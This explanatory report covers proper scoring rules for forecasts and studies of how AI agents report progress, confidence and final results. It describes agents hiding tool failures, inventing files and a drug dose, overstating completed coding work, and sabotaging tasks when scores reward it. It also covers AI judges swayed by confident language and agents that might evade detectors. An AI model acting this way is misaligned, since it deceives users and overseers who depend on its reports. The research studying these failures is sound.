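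### How forecasting platforms score people

Forecasting websites use similar methods to reward people for being right early. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* defines a good forecast as an accurate one made earlier than other good forecasts. By this standard, predicting an industry's annual sales to within 1% is more impressive a year before the figures come out than five days before.

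Members of the public forecast world events on Good Judgment Open. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that the site calculates a Brier score for each day on which a forecaster has an active forecast, and carries her forecast forward until she changes it. The site averages these scores, subtracts the crowd's median score averaged over the same days, and multiplies the result by the share of days on which she had a forecast. Forecasters can't withdraw a forecast to escape a bad score.

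Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that this scoring rule is not proper. The problem is that a question often closes as soon as the event happens, so the weight on early forecasts depends on the outcome. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question closes after a year. The forecast for the first two weeks makes up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. A forecaster who will correctly say 0% after that should choose her first forecast r to minimise

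0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52)r².

She does best by forecasting 74%, although she believes the probability is 10%. Her expected score is then 0.026, compared with 0.081 for the honest forecast (lower is better).

Sempere and Lawsen found a similar pattern in forecasts on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The probabilities forecasters gave were too high at first. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that forecasters did this deliberately, and a single question is weak evidence.

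A principal would make the same mistake by averaging an agent's scores over the steps it completed when failing tasks end early. Suppose a task has a 20% chance of crashing after step 2 and otherwise succeeds after ten steps. The report at step 1 counts for half the score after a crash but a tenth after a success. An agent that believes a crash is 20% likely therefore does best to report a 56% chance of one, which the principal might mistake for caution.

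Metaculus, another public forecasting site, avoids the problem by averaging scores over the scheduled life of the question. Its *Scores FAQ* explains that if a question closes early, the remaining days count as zeros. Without the zeros, a forecaster asked whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 would do best to start near 100%, because the question can close early only if the answer is yes. In the crash example, always dividing by ten makes 20% the best report again. The zeros could still distort the behaviour of an agent that can end its own task. It gains by prolonging the task if scores are always positive, and by ending it early if they are always negative.

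Metaculus counts each day before a person's first forecast as a zero in their average score, so anyone who expects a positive score should start early. In the site's example, a forecaster says 40% on the second of five days, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth, and the event happens. Her 70% forecast also counts on the fourth day because she left it in place, so her daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, for an average of 27.

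### What users complain about

Averaging scores over time rewards frequent updating as well as good judgement. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, an essay by a user of Good Judgment Open, points out that people can improve their scores by routinely lowering a forecast as a deadline approaches. In the comments, a Metaculus user says he rose in the rankings while updating several times a week and slipped after cutting back to once every three to six weeks.

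Metaculus accepts this drawback because it wants accurate forecasts in real time. It has considered rankings that use only one early forecast per question, which would be fairer to people with little time but wouldn't reward forecasters for reporting later news. Rewarding attention mostly benefits a principal supervising a task, and is a problem only if she also uses the scores to decide whose judgement to trust.

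Forecasters who can choose their questions may avoid hard ones. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose probability is between 10% and 90%, even if she knows the exact probability. A principal should therefore decide which tasks need forecasts. Good Judgment Open instead adds up scores relative to the crowd and gives zero for a skipped question, but this can encourage people to copy the crowd's forecast on questions they know nothing about. Metaculus discourages copying by initially hiding the crowd's forecast on many tournament questions.

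Prizes also distort incentives. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she reported honestly, but 17.3% when she misstated her uncertainty on two questions. Metaculus now divides tournament prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total score, and considers this essentially proper when there are many independent questions.

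Competition also discourages people from explaining their forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the ten top-ranked Metaculus forecasters had commented on at most 21% of the questions they forecast. One leading forecaster said he had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because sharing didn't benefit him.

### Paying several forecasters

Paying each forecaster a time-weighted score for her own reports, without comparing her with others, would remove most of this rivalry, but the principal would pay many times for the same information. Market scoring rules limit the cost, but they can give Alice a reason to mislead Bob when she reports both before and after him. Ban proposes three ways to make Alice honest.

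One option is to pay everyone the score of the final forecast, which gives Alice an incentive to report honestly but not early. People who know nothing can join, repeat the current forecast and collect the same reward, so the total cost has no limit. Ban warns against refusing to pay for repeated forecasts, because uninformed people would then make small, meaningless changes to get paid.

Another approach is to score each of Alice's predictions by how much it improves on the previous forecast, then pay her only the lowest of these scores. A further prediction can lower her pay but never raise it, so she makes one honest prediction at the moment she thinks best. This brings back the timing problem that Azar and colleagues studied, and she won't report anything she learns afterwards. In the ten-step task, an agent that had made an optimistic forecast at step 1 would have no reason to report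 a fault at step 3. The principal must also prevent people from using a second account.

Ban prefers discounting later predictions. Someone who replaces an old forecast made at time t′ with a new one at time t receives

k(t)·S(new forecast, Y) − k(t′)·S(old forecast, Y),

where k falls over time. The scores must be zero or negative, as with the logarithmic rule, or an honest prediction could have a negative expected payment. Discounting makes the accuracy of Alice's first report more important than anything she could gain by correcting Bob later.

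The necessary discount depends on how their information is related. The table applies Ban's formula for the logarithmic rule to forecasts of a number, assuming that errors are normally distributed and that there is no informative opening forecast. It shows the weight Alice's first forecast must have, as a multiple of the weight on the later ones.

| Correlation between their errors | Bob's errors as large as Alice's | Bob's errors twice as large |
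|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| −0.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| −0.5 | No discount needed | 1.2 |
| 0 | No discount needed | No discount needed |
| 0.9 | No discount needed | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | No discount needed | 49 |

Ban proves that for such forecasts, a steep enough discount makes Alice honest and prompt unless the correlation is perfect. This holds even under the quadratic rule.

When the XOR of two fair bits determines the outcome, anyone who knows the outcome and one bit can work out the other. Announcing the first bit earns nothing, however heavily early reports are weighted. If each bit instead has a 60% chance of being 1, an early report would have to count about 35 times as much as a later one just to make Alice prefer honesty to silence.

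A very steep discount leaves little reward for news that arrives late, but a principal may choose one because she rarely knows how forecasters' information is related. If the multiplier halves at every step, a report at step 9 counts for 1/256 as much as one at step 1, although a fault that appears at step 9 may still be worth hearing about. Ban suggests discounting by the number of predictions instead of by time, so that the discount is steepest when news breaks and everyone rushes to update. He also suggests resetting the discount at unannounced times.

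Chen and colleagues had earlier proposed a different discount, which multiplies both the new score and the old one by the same factor. They studied two traders with independent signals who take turns indefinitely. Traders can keep bluffing under this rule, but the public forecast converges on the one that both signals together justify. Suppose the factor halves after each pair of turns, and the separate values of the two signals always add up to at least half their joint value. Chen and colleagues' bound then implies that at most 13% of the original gap in expected logarithmic score remains after 20 turns.

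Ban considers the difference between the two discounts crucial because under his rule the payments still cancel along the chain of forecasts, which his proofs require. In the three-turn game, however, Alice faces the same kind of choice under either rule, because both make her later correction worth less relative to her first report. Chen and colleagues' result is weaker partly because it covers even slight discounts.

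For a single agent, the weighted sum applies the same kind of discount as Chen and colleagues'. It rewards each improvement on the agent's previous report, multiplied by the total weight of the new report and all later ones. In the ten-step task, changing the report from 0.64 to 0.25 after the fault is worth 0.8 × 0.152 = 0.122 at step 3 but only 0.3 × 0.152 = 0.046 at step 8.

### Asking what the agent expects to learn

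The principal could ask the agent at the start what it expects to learn, so that its silence is easier to interpret. *Dynamic Belief Elicitation* (Chambers and Lambert, 2018) shows how to reward an honest answer when she can check only the final outcome.

In their example, a person is about to take a pass-fail test. She can take $6 now, or wait until after the test and choose between a bet that pays $10 if she passed and one that pays $10 if she failed. Someone who thinks she has a 50% chance of passing, and expects to learn nothing from taking the test, values the later choice at $5 and takes the $6. Someone with the same 50% belief who expects to know afterward how she did values the later choice at $10 and waits. An ordinary scoring rule for the first forecast would not distinguish between these two people.

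The ten-step task works in the same way. Before it starts, the agent should report that its belief after step 3 will be 0.25 with probability 0.4 and 0.9 with probability 0.6. Chambers and Lambert's procedure then goes as follows.

1. The principal draws two numbers, A and B, at random between 0 and 1.
2. From the agent's statement, she calculates what it would expect to earn from choosing, after step 3, between a sure payment of B and a bet that pays 1 if the task succeeds.
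3. If A is at least as large as this amount, she pays A. Otherwise the agent makes that choice after step 3.

Suppose B is 0.5. An agent that sees the fault will take the 0.5, and one that doesn't will take the bet, which is worth 0.9. In advance, the choice is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. An agent that expected to learn nothing would value it at 0.64. If A is 0.7, an agent that falsely claims it will learn nothing gets 0.7 instead of a choice worth 0.74. Because the agent doesn't know which numbers will come up, any false statement could cost it money.

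The principal can also obtain an exact belief after step 3 by asking for it before drawing A and B, then making both choices on the agent's behalf. Chambers and Lambert prove that honesty is the agent's only optimal policy at both stages, and they extend the method to any number of periods.

Adding two standard scores together doesn't work. If the principal used one score for the belief after step 3 and another for how well the agent had predicted that belief, the agent could adjust its later report to match its prediction. A small adjustment barely worsens the Brier score but noticeably improves the score for the prediction.

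Chambers and Lambert's procedure gives only a small incentive to be honest, though. In the ten-step task, falsely saying that it will learn nothing lowers an agent's expected pay from 0.791 to 0.788. The principal would have to make the payments almost 100 times larger to outweigh the 0.25 that an agent with a fault can gain by keeping quiet. The procedure also assumes that the agent has clear expectations about its own future beliefs, which may be unrealistic on an unfamiliar task.

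### When the agent can make the task fail

An agent that carries out the task can make its forecasts more accurate by failing on purpose. Suppose it receives R for success and Brier rewards with a total weight of W. If it tries, with a probability p of success, and reports honestly, it expects

pR + W[1 − p(1 − p)].

If it makes sure that the task fails and always reports zero, it gets W. Trying therefore pays more only if

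R > W(1 − p).

Suppose W is 1 and R is 0.5. In the ten-step task, an agent with the fault would expect 0.94 from trying and 1 from certain failure, so it would sabotage the task. An agent without the fault would expect 1.36 from trying, so it would keep trying. Raising R to at least W removes the incentive for sabotage at any p above zero, even after the agent has made pessimistic reports, which give it a further reason to want failure. R must be higher still if trying takes effort.

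The logarithmic rule offers no such guarantee. With natural logarithms, R must exceed 2.2W if the chance of success is 0.25 and 5.6W if it is 0.01, and the minimum keeps rising as the chance falls. A principal who wants the agent to persist with difficult tasks therefore has a reason to prefer the Brier score.

### When a warning stops the task

A principal who stops a task after a warning has no outcome to score the warning against. Treating every stopped task as a failure would encourage agents to exaggerate, because an agent that reported no chance of success would get a perfect score. Not paying for stopped tasks would discourage agents from giving warnings.

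Research on decision markets, where forecasts help determine what the principal does, suggests a solution. The principal lets each flagged task continue with a fixed probability q and multiplies the scores from those that continue by 1/q. The agent has a probability q of receiving 1/q times the usual score, so its expected score is the same as if every task ran to the end.

The principal must multiply both the accuracy scores and the payment for success, R, by 1/q. Suppose she multiplies only the accuracy scores, and flags tasks when the agent reports a chance of success below 0.3. An agent that believes its chance is 0.25 can report 0.3, which lowers its expected accuracy score by only 0.0025W and keeps its full chance of earning R.

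The agent's pay becomes much more variable as q falls. The table shows the accuracy payment for an honest agent that has seen the fault, with W = 1.

| Share of flagged tasks that continue | Multiplier | Average payment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.81 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.81 | 8.4 |

A risk-averse agent might avoid this gamble by reporting a probability just above the cutoff. The principal also has to let some tasks run that she would rather stop, and the agent must believe she will. This may be acceptable if failure only wastes computing time, but not if it could delete a customer's data. In that case, she could let the flagged tasks continue on a copy of the system where they can do no damage.

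If the principal sends help in response to warnings, she should ask for the chance of success without help and sometimes withhold the help at random. Otherwise, help that works will make an accurate warning look wrong.

### When nobody ever learns the outcome

Some questions never get a definite answer, such as whether a design was the best one available. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), Srinivasan, Karger and Chen propose scoring forecasts against a later forecast instead of the outcome. The market has some chance of closing after each report. Once it closes, everyone except the last few forecasters is paid according to how well their reports match the final forecast.

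This can work because honest beliefs form a martingale. If the last forecaster knows everything Alice knows and more, Alice should expect the final forecast to equal her current belief on average. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium.

Alice can gain by exaggerating because her report influences the forecast used to score it. Suppose an event has even odds and Alice has evidence that is right 80% of the time. If she reports 0.8, her expected payment under the base-2 logarithmic rule is 0.278. If she reports 0.9 and a final forecaster with one independent 80% signal believes her, the final forecast moves towards her exaggeration and her expected payment rises to 0.478. If the principal could score her against the actual outcome, the same exaggeration would lower her expected payment from 0.278 to 0.214. The more independent evidence later forecasters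 have, the less Alice gains by exaggerating.

Later forecasters are a poor check on an earlier one if they make the same mistakes. Copies of the same AI model could all overlook a flaw in a design, agree that the design was sound, and earn high scores for agreeing.

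## What AI agents report midway and at the end

Researchers can check an AI agent's interim reports if they can see the true state of its task when it makes them. Several teams did this in 2026, mostly with simulated customer service, web research and coding. Many of the agents reported far less reliably midway than at the end, although some of the newest were more reliable midway. When agents got their final reports wrong, they usually claimed too much.

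Errors in these reports matter because software often acts on them. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang and colleagues surveyed 17 frameworks for building agents and found that 13 normally let a signal from the model decide whether the agent continues or stops. A model that wrongly signals completion can therefore end its own task.

### Progress reports checked against the task

Wang and colleagues modified τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer, by requiring the agent to end each message to the customer with one of four labels: gathering information, about to act, partway through, or complete. To find the correct label, the researchers replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and checked its state before looking at the agent's answer. The state was the same whether the agent was gathering information or about to act, so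 they accepted either label until the agent had changed something.

Eleven models attempted the full set of 114 telecom tasks. Four usually left the label out, while the other seven gave one at least 93% of the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at more than 90% of checkpoints before they acted. The table shows the results after acting for these two models, three others from the full run, and Claude Opus 5, which completed a partial run.

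| Model | Correct partway through | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.7% | 63.6% |

Five models labeled their progress least accurately partway through the task. In 82% to 90% of their wrong midway labels, they reported a stage before any change, and in the rest they reported that the task was complete. Most of these errors therefore understated progress, which one would not expect from an agent hiding bad news. They could still mislead a principal who wants to know whether it is safe to stop, because an agent that says it is about to act may already have changed the customer's account. The errors also persisted. In two thirds of GPT-4.1's runs with at least two midway checkpoints, every midway label was wrong.

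The last three models in the table had the opposite problem. When they mislabeled the stage after completing a task, they always named an earlier one, possibly because they were waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was gone. Excluding tasks that end with a transfer to a human, GPT-6 Astra never reported completion at the 42 checkpoints before such a confirmation. The benchmark counts this as an error, but a careful human agent might do the same. Wang and colleagues identified confirmations by keywords such as "fixed", and they don't claim to have shown that caution explains the pattern.

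The older and newer models ran with different reasoning settings, so the table is not a clean comparison between them. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also wrapped some or all of their messages in a data format that the scoring program rejected. The figures above count the labels inside the wrapper. Under the strict rule, which rejects wrapped messages, GPT-6 Astra scored zero at every stage.

### A scripted test of when agents report

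Researchers can't choose when a report is due in a natural conversation, so Wang and colleagues built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants. They wrote the conversation leading up to each checkpoint, so every model continued from the same history. Four checkpoints in each task called for a report, and the fifth called for using a tool without reporting.

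Six of the seven models in the main test were significantly more likely to report correctly at the end than earlier, by 29 to 89 percentage points. The most extreme, Qwen3.5-35B, reported correctly 97.9% of the time once the task was finished, but only 2.9% of the time when one step was done and another remained. GPT-5.5 was the exception, scoring between 34.5% and 58.2% at all four stages.

Wrong labels accounted for a much smaller share of the failures here than in the telecom tasks. In a repeat of the test, the researchers examined the two checkpoints where the model could have taken its next action. There, the models called a tool instead of reporting 48% of the time, replied without a label 25% of the time, and reported correctly only 11% of the time.

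Some of those tool calls are arguably failures to ask permission. The instructions told the model to confirm with the user before any consequential action, but required a label only when it wrote a reply. An agent that went to the next step without confirming therefore had no reply to label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and also report a score that excludes the tool calls. On that score, the gap between earlier and final reports nearly disappears for two models but remains large for others.

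Simple remedies had limited effects. A reminder just before the model's answer cut missing labels from 25% to 17% at those two checkpoints, but tool calls remained at about half. In models with gaps of 52 points or more, turning on reasoning changed the accuracy of the earlier reports by between −12.5 and +7.5 points.

When the researchers asked nine models for a label only in the final reply, the models complied 99.0% of the time on average. When the requirement applied throughout, the same models gave a correct label 97.8% of the time at the end but 43.7% of the time before then.

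The models' accuracy at the end may be partly habit. After the model had completed a task and reported this, the scripted user thanked it. The model was supposed to reply without a label, but the nine models added one in 63% to 100% of cases. A model that tends to close with a completion label will look accurate at the end even if it doesn't track its progress.

Reports also changed even when the state of the task stayed the same. In one experiment, researchers removed the tool needed for the remaining step and told the model that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The models may have meant that their own part was done, but the reports were scored on whether the user's whole request was finished.

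A principal who reacts too strictly to missing reports can reduce the share of tasks that agents complete. Wang and colleagues ran live versions of the tasks under two arrangements. Agents completed 40.8% of tasks when a missing label ended the session, and 53.8% when control returned to the user whenever the model made no tool call. Missing labels ended 22.7% of the runs under the first arrangement, while false claims of completion ended only 1.6%. The extra reporting instructions in the first arrangement may also have contributed to its lower completion rate.

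### Confidence halfway through a task

The principal can see from a stage label how far the agent has got, but a decision to intervene depends more on whether the agent is likely to succeed. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stated confidence can show this early. Five open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) searched the web to answer hard questions and stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The questions came from BrowseComp, which tests persistent web searching, its Chinese counterpart, and the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted each question eight times.

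At the last step, the agents' confidence separated successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUROC was no more than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through. Measures based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words did worse, and combining several measures didn't help.

Li and colleagues offer an innocent explanation, which they call path switching. An agent often abandons one line of search for another, so its early confidence is in an approach that won't determine the answer. In one example, the agent must identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searches for headmasters who became ambassadors, with confidence of 70% and then 65%. It then looks for the schools of Nobel laureates, and finds a promising name only when it combines the clues.

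The researchers searched for phrases like "let me try a different approach" and found at least one such switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The true numbers are probably higher, because this search missed about a quarter of the switches that human readers found in a sample. For BrowseComp questions of medium difficulty, one model's AUROC rose from 0.54 just before the last switch to 0.82 five steps after it. The rise was similar for easy and hard questions.

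This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The steps after the last switch are also the closest to the end, when the agent may already have found and checked an answer. Confidence could become more informative for that reason alone.

The wording of the question also complicates the results. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues asked agents how likely the current step was to find useful information, without mentioning the final answer. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, although only 31% of runs succeeded. Li and colleagues call this overconfidence, but 77% could have been a reasonable answer to the question they asked. They also tried two prompts about the final answer. Confidence again predicted success poorly until near the end, but this check covered only one model and two of the three sets of questions.

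*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked coding agents for their chance of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Confidence fell during 71% of the GPT runs and 97% of the Claude runs. But it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, and the averages for the two groups stayed within 0.05 of each other. A principal who stopped runs when confidence fell would therefore have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones.

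*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) had eight models forecast the outcome of tasks in a simulated physical environment. The models kept the same forecast from one report to the next 87.5% of the time, and 91% of these unchanged forecasts predicted complete success. Yet all eight models generally lowered their confidence after an explicit error, such as an unreachable destination. They therefore lowered their confidence more readily than they changed their forecasts, and a principal who read only the forecasts would often have missed the bad news.

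Early confidence was more useful on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line coding tasks. For three of the models Li and colleagues tested, AUROC halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78. They suggest that an early mistake is harder to escape than a fruitless search because commands leave lasting changes. Agents did switch approach less often on these tasks, about twice per run. This explanation doesn't account for the weak midway confidence of the coding agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, although the two studies used different models, tasks and questions.

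For web research, Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the agent finishes and restarting if its final confidence is low. Flagging runs whose confidence was below 90% halfway through caught 96% of failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, close to the 62% failure rate across all runs. At the end, the same threshold caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed.

They also compared two existing methods that act on the agent's confidence. One makes the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence drops below 80%. The other restarts a finished run if its final confidence is below 90%, and tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave more correct answers for a similar number of steps with both models tested and on all three sets of questions.

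The advice suits tasks that an agent can repeat without harm. A failed web search wastes time and money but does no damage that needs repair. But if an agent might delete customer data, its principal needs the warning before the last step.

### Final reports that hide failures

An accurate final report would at least let the principal decide whether to try again. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents admit failure when something outside their control stops them from doing as asked. They gave 11 models 200 tasks with broken tools, missing files or inadequate information. The user saw only the final report. The table shows how often that report hid the problem, averaged over the models.

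| What went wrong | What counted as hiding it | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files did not work | Answering without mentioning the failure | 62.5% |
| The file lacked the necessary information | Answering without mentioning the gap | 76.4% |
| The requested file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Using the other file without disclosing this | 53.6% |
| There was no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% |
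| The file to download did not exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% |

In the download tasks, agents sometimes invented the file, saved it under the requested name and then analysed it. This happened in 22% of tasks with no download tool and in 45% of tasks where the file did not exist. These figures exclude cases where the agent gave any hint that the file was artificial.

Every model hid some failures, but the rates varied widely. GPT-5 always reported when it could not find a nonexistent file, but when it could not download a file because it lacked a tool, it failed to report this 72.5% of the time. Its developers had trained it specifically against deception, and Guo and colleagues think this probably explains its better results. If so, the training did not carry over well to a closely related problem.

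These rates don't show how often agents misreport ordinary work, because the researchers designed every task to go wrong. GPT-5 also judged all the reports, including its own. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

### Final reports in real coding work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the record of the agent's earlier actions, and another checked the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went further than the record supported. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more.

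To see what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues studied a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. The claims came from an earlier collection in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Most of the others misdescribed a result, attributed it to the wrong version or component, or gave a faulty technical explanation. These figures exclude errors that nobody noticed, because every case required a challenge and an admission.

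Many of the overstated reports described real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong online repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. A principal who checked only that the tests had passed would have accepted this report. In another case, an agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version.

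Sorting out such a claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and less than six minutes.

Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 coding sessions and found that breakdowns visible in developers' complaints became less common over time, but agents' inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Because the total fell, inaccurate reports did not necessarily become more frequent.

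A smaller study, *AgentSWE* (2026), asked coding agents to build or improve other agents and compared their final reports with the records. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a principal should check claims of success first.

Claims by agents in simulated physical environments were even less justified. According to *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), between 65% and 88% of false reports of success, depending on the model, came when the agent had made no progress. When an agent succeeded and reported it, the report came within about two steps of reaching the goal, but this figure leaves out runs in which the agent never reported.

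Using another AI model to judge the final report can make the problem worse. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signalled completion, 76% of failures came with a false claim of success. AI judges tended to treat confident language and long sequences of actions as evidence of success. A principal who based rewards on these judgements would encourage agents to sound confident.

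A judge does better if it checks each claim against the record. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and the types of error they had found. They compared it with the same model, given the same records but asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
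| Macro-F1 (average accuracy score for faithful and unfaithful claims) | 93.1% | 80.4% |

Some of the detector's false alarms occurred because its standard of proof was too strict. In one, it flagged an agent's statement that installing software packages had created a file, because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. The command normally creates this file, so the researchers had accepted the statement.

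FaithDetector checks the claims in a report, so an agent could pass by leaving out a failed test and describing everything else truthfully. Yang and colleagues recognise that rewarding reports for containing no false claims would favour omission. They suggest testing any scoring method on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. They also warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector might learn to evade it.

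### Why the information is missing or wrong

An agent may fail to report something, or report it falsely, because it doesn't know, nobody asked, it can't say, or it is deliberately withholding what it knows. Several of these studies include follow-up tests that help tell these causes apart.

Wang and colleagues asked models directly about the state of a task after their reports had gone wrong. In one group of cases, the user still had to supply information, and the model had replied sensibly but left out the stage label. When asked separately to name the stage, models were right in 98% of 2,654 requests. They had enough information to report, but the standing instruction had failed to prompt them. In another group, models had claimed completion with a step still to go. The researchers asked 820 times and every answer repeated the error, so asking again did not help when the model's assessment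 was wrong.

Mistaken assessments also seem to explain the failures in *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026), in which four models each tried to fix 50 real software bugs, five times per bug. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but only 44% passed the tests, and for 19 bugs all five fixes failed. Mehta calls such cases silent semantic failures, because nothing crashes and the work looks finished. The five failed fixes for a bug tended to resemble one another, which suggests that the model misread the bug in the same way each time. Asking GPT-5 to explain the bug first, or to write a failing test, barely changed its success rate (46% and 44%, respectively). If the model didn't know that its fixes were wrong, it wasn't withholding bad news. However, Mehta counted submitted fixes and did not ask the models how confident they were, so the study can't rule out that they had doubts they didn't report.

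An agent's stated confidence may not reflect the available evidence of trouble. Li and colleagues used a second model to monitor GLM-4.7 for signs such as repeated failed searches while it worked on BrowseComp questions. Halfway through, the observer predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. The agent had access to the same failed searches, so it might have been able to give a better warning. But the observer's task was to assess the risk of failure, while the question in the agent's main prompt was only about its current step.

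Explicit requests also reduced hidden failures in the study by Guo and colleagues. When told not to guess and to report any problems promptly, three models hid 25% to 50% of their failures, down from 64% to 83%. The agents could therefore have reported many of the problems they originally omitted if told to, though a substantial share of the omissions remains unexplained.

Sometimes the required format leaves no room to report a problem. An agent that must pick one of four answers can't easily add that the file wouldn't open. When Guo and colleagues removed such requirements, the rate of hidden failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% in one model, from 87.5% to 52.5% in another and from 95% to 72.5% in the third. Principals often impose strict formats to make agents more dependable, and could avoid this side effect by adding a field for reporting problems.

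When Wang and colleagues told the models in StageIF the true stage, this closed at most about a sixth of the gap between earlier and final reports in the six models with a clear gap. Not knowing the stage therefore doesn't fully explain the missing labels. Neither does difficulty with the format, because the same models could produce a correctly formatted label at the end. Reporting may compete with the next action, and a model with a useful tool available may tend to use it rather than report. If so, models would be least likely to report in the middle of a task, whether the news was good or bad.

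The invented files and answers that Guo and colleagues found are the most likely cases of deliberate withholding. In one case, the agent's log recorded that it had found no dose for a drug, but the agent then reported a specific dose with a plausible explanation, so it clearly had the information it left out. Forgetting to send a status message also would not easily explain inventing a document and then analysing it as though it were the original.

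This evidence still doesn't meet Shi and colleagues' standard for strategic deception, which requires signs that a system misled someone in order to advance an objective. Guo and colleagues use a looser definition, under which an agent deceives if its final report implies success but its actions show failure. They suggest that models may have learned to give complete and helpful-looking answers, and may treat an error message from a tool as a minor obstacle. A model with those habits could invent a file without aiming to mislead the user. The reports alone can't distinguish these habits from strategic deception, but evidence from inside the model might help.

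None of these studies shows that final-only scoring causes the pattern, because they compared finished models, tasks and instructions and did not train the same model under different scoring rules. Developers may well have rewarded many of these models mainly for results, yet the models differ greatly in where their reports fail. GPT-5.5's midway errors mostly understated its progress, and GPT-6 Astra was accurate midway even though its labels earned no reward during the test. Yang and colleagues propose training agents with feedback on individual claims while keeping the tasks the same, which would come closer to testing the cause. Training that scores an agent's confidence at every step changes the incentive for interim reports more directly.

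## Training AI agents to state confidence at every step

Developers can build a proper scoring rule into the reward they use to train an AI model. The simplest versions score one statement of confidence, which the model makes after finishing its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a version that several later teams have built on, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

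Y − (q − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the model states its true confidence, an answer with probability p of being correct earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. The model therefore still does best to give the answer most likely to be right, although this can fail if the Brier term has too much weight, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

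Damani and colleagues trained a model on questions that require facts from more than one passage. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. This error was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 after RLCR. Accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%), and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69.

RLCR scores confidence only at the end of a task, so in a long task it leaves interim reports as unconstrained as any other final-only scoring does. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search for information over several turns, but also scored only the confidence attached to the final answer.

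### Scoring each step against the outcome

Hathidara proposes scoring the confidence an agent states at every step. The target at step t is P(Y = 1 | h_t), the probability that the attempt will succeed given h_t, everything the agent has seen and done so far. Hathidara prefers this to asking whether the current step is correct, because a long task usually has many acceptable routes and only the outcome gives a clear label.

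The labels cost nothing extra. Hathidara uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that already compares several attempts at each task, so each attempt's outcome can serve as the label for every step in it. If the agent states confidence c at a step, that step's reward r is the Brier reward, 1 − (c − Y)², plus a small reward for using the right format and, in some versions, a term that affects how the confidences are spread. The step's advantage, or weight in training, is

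(Y − average Y in the group) + (r − average r in the group).

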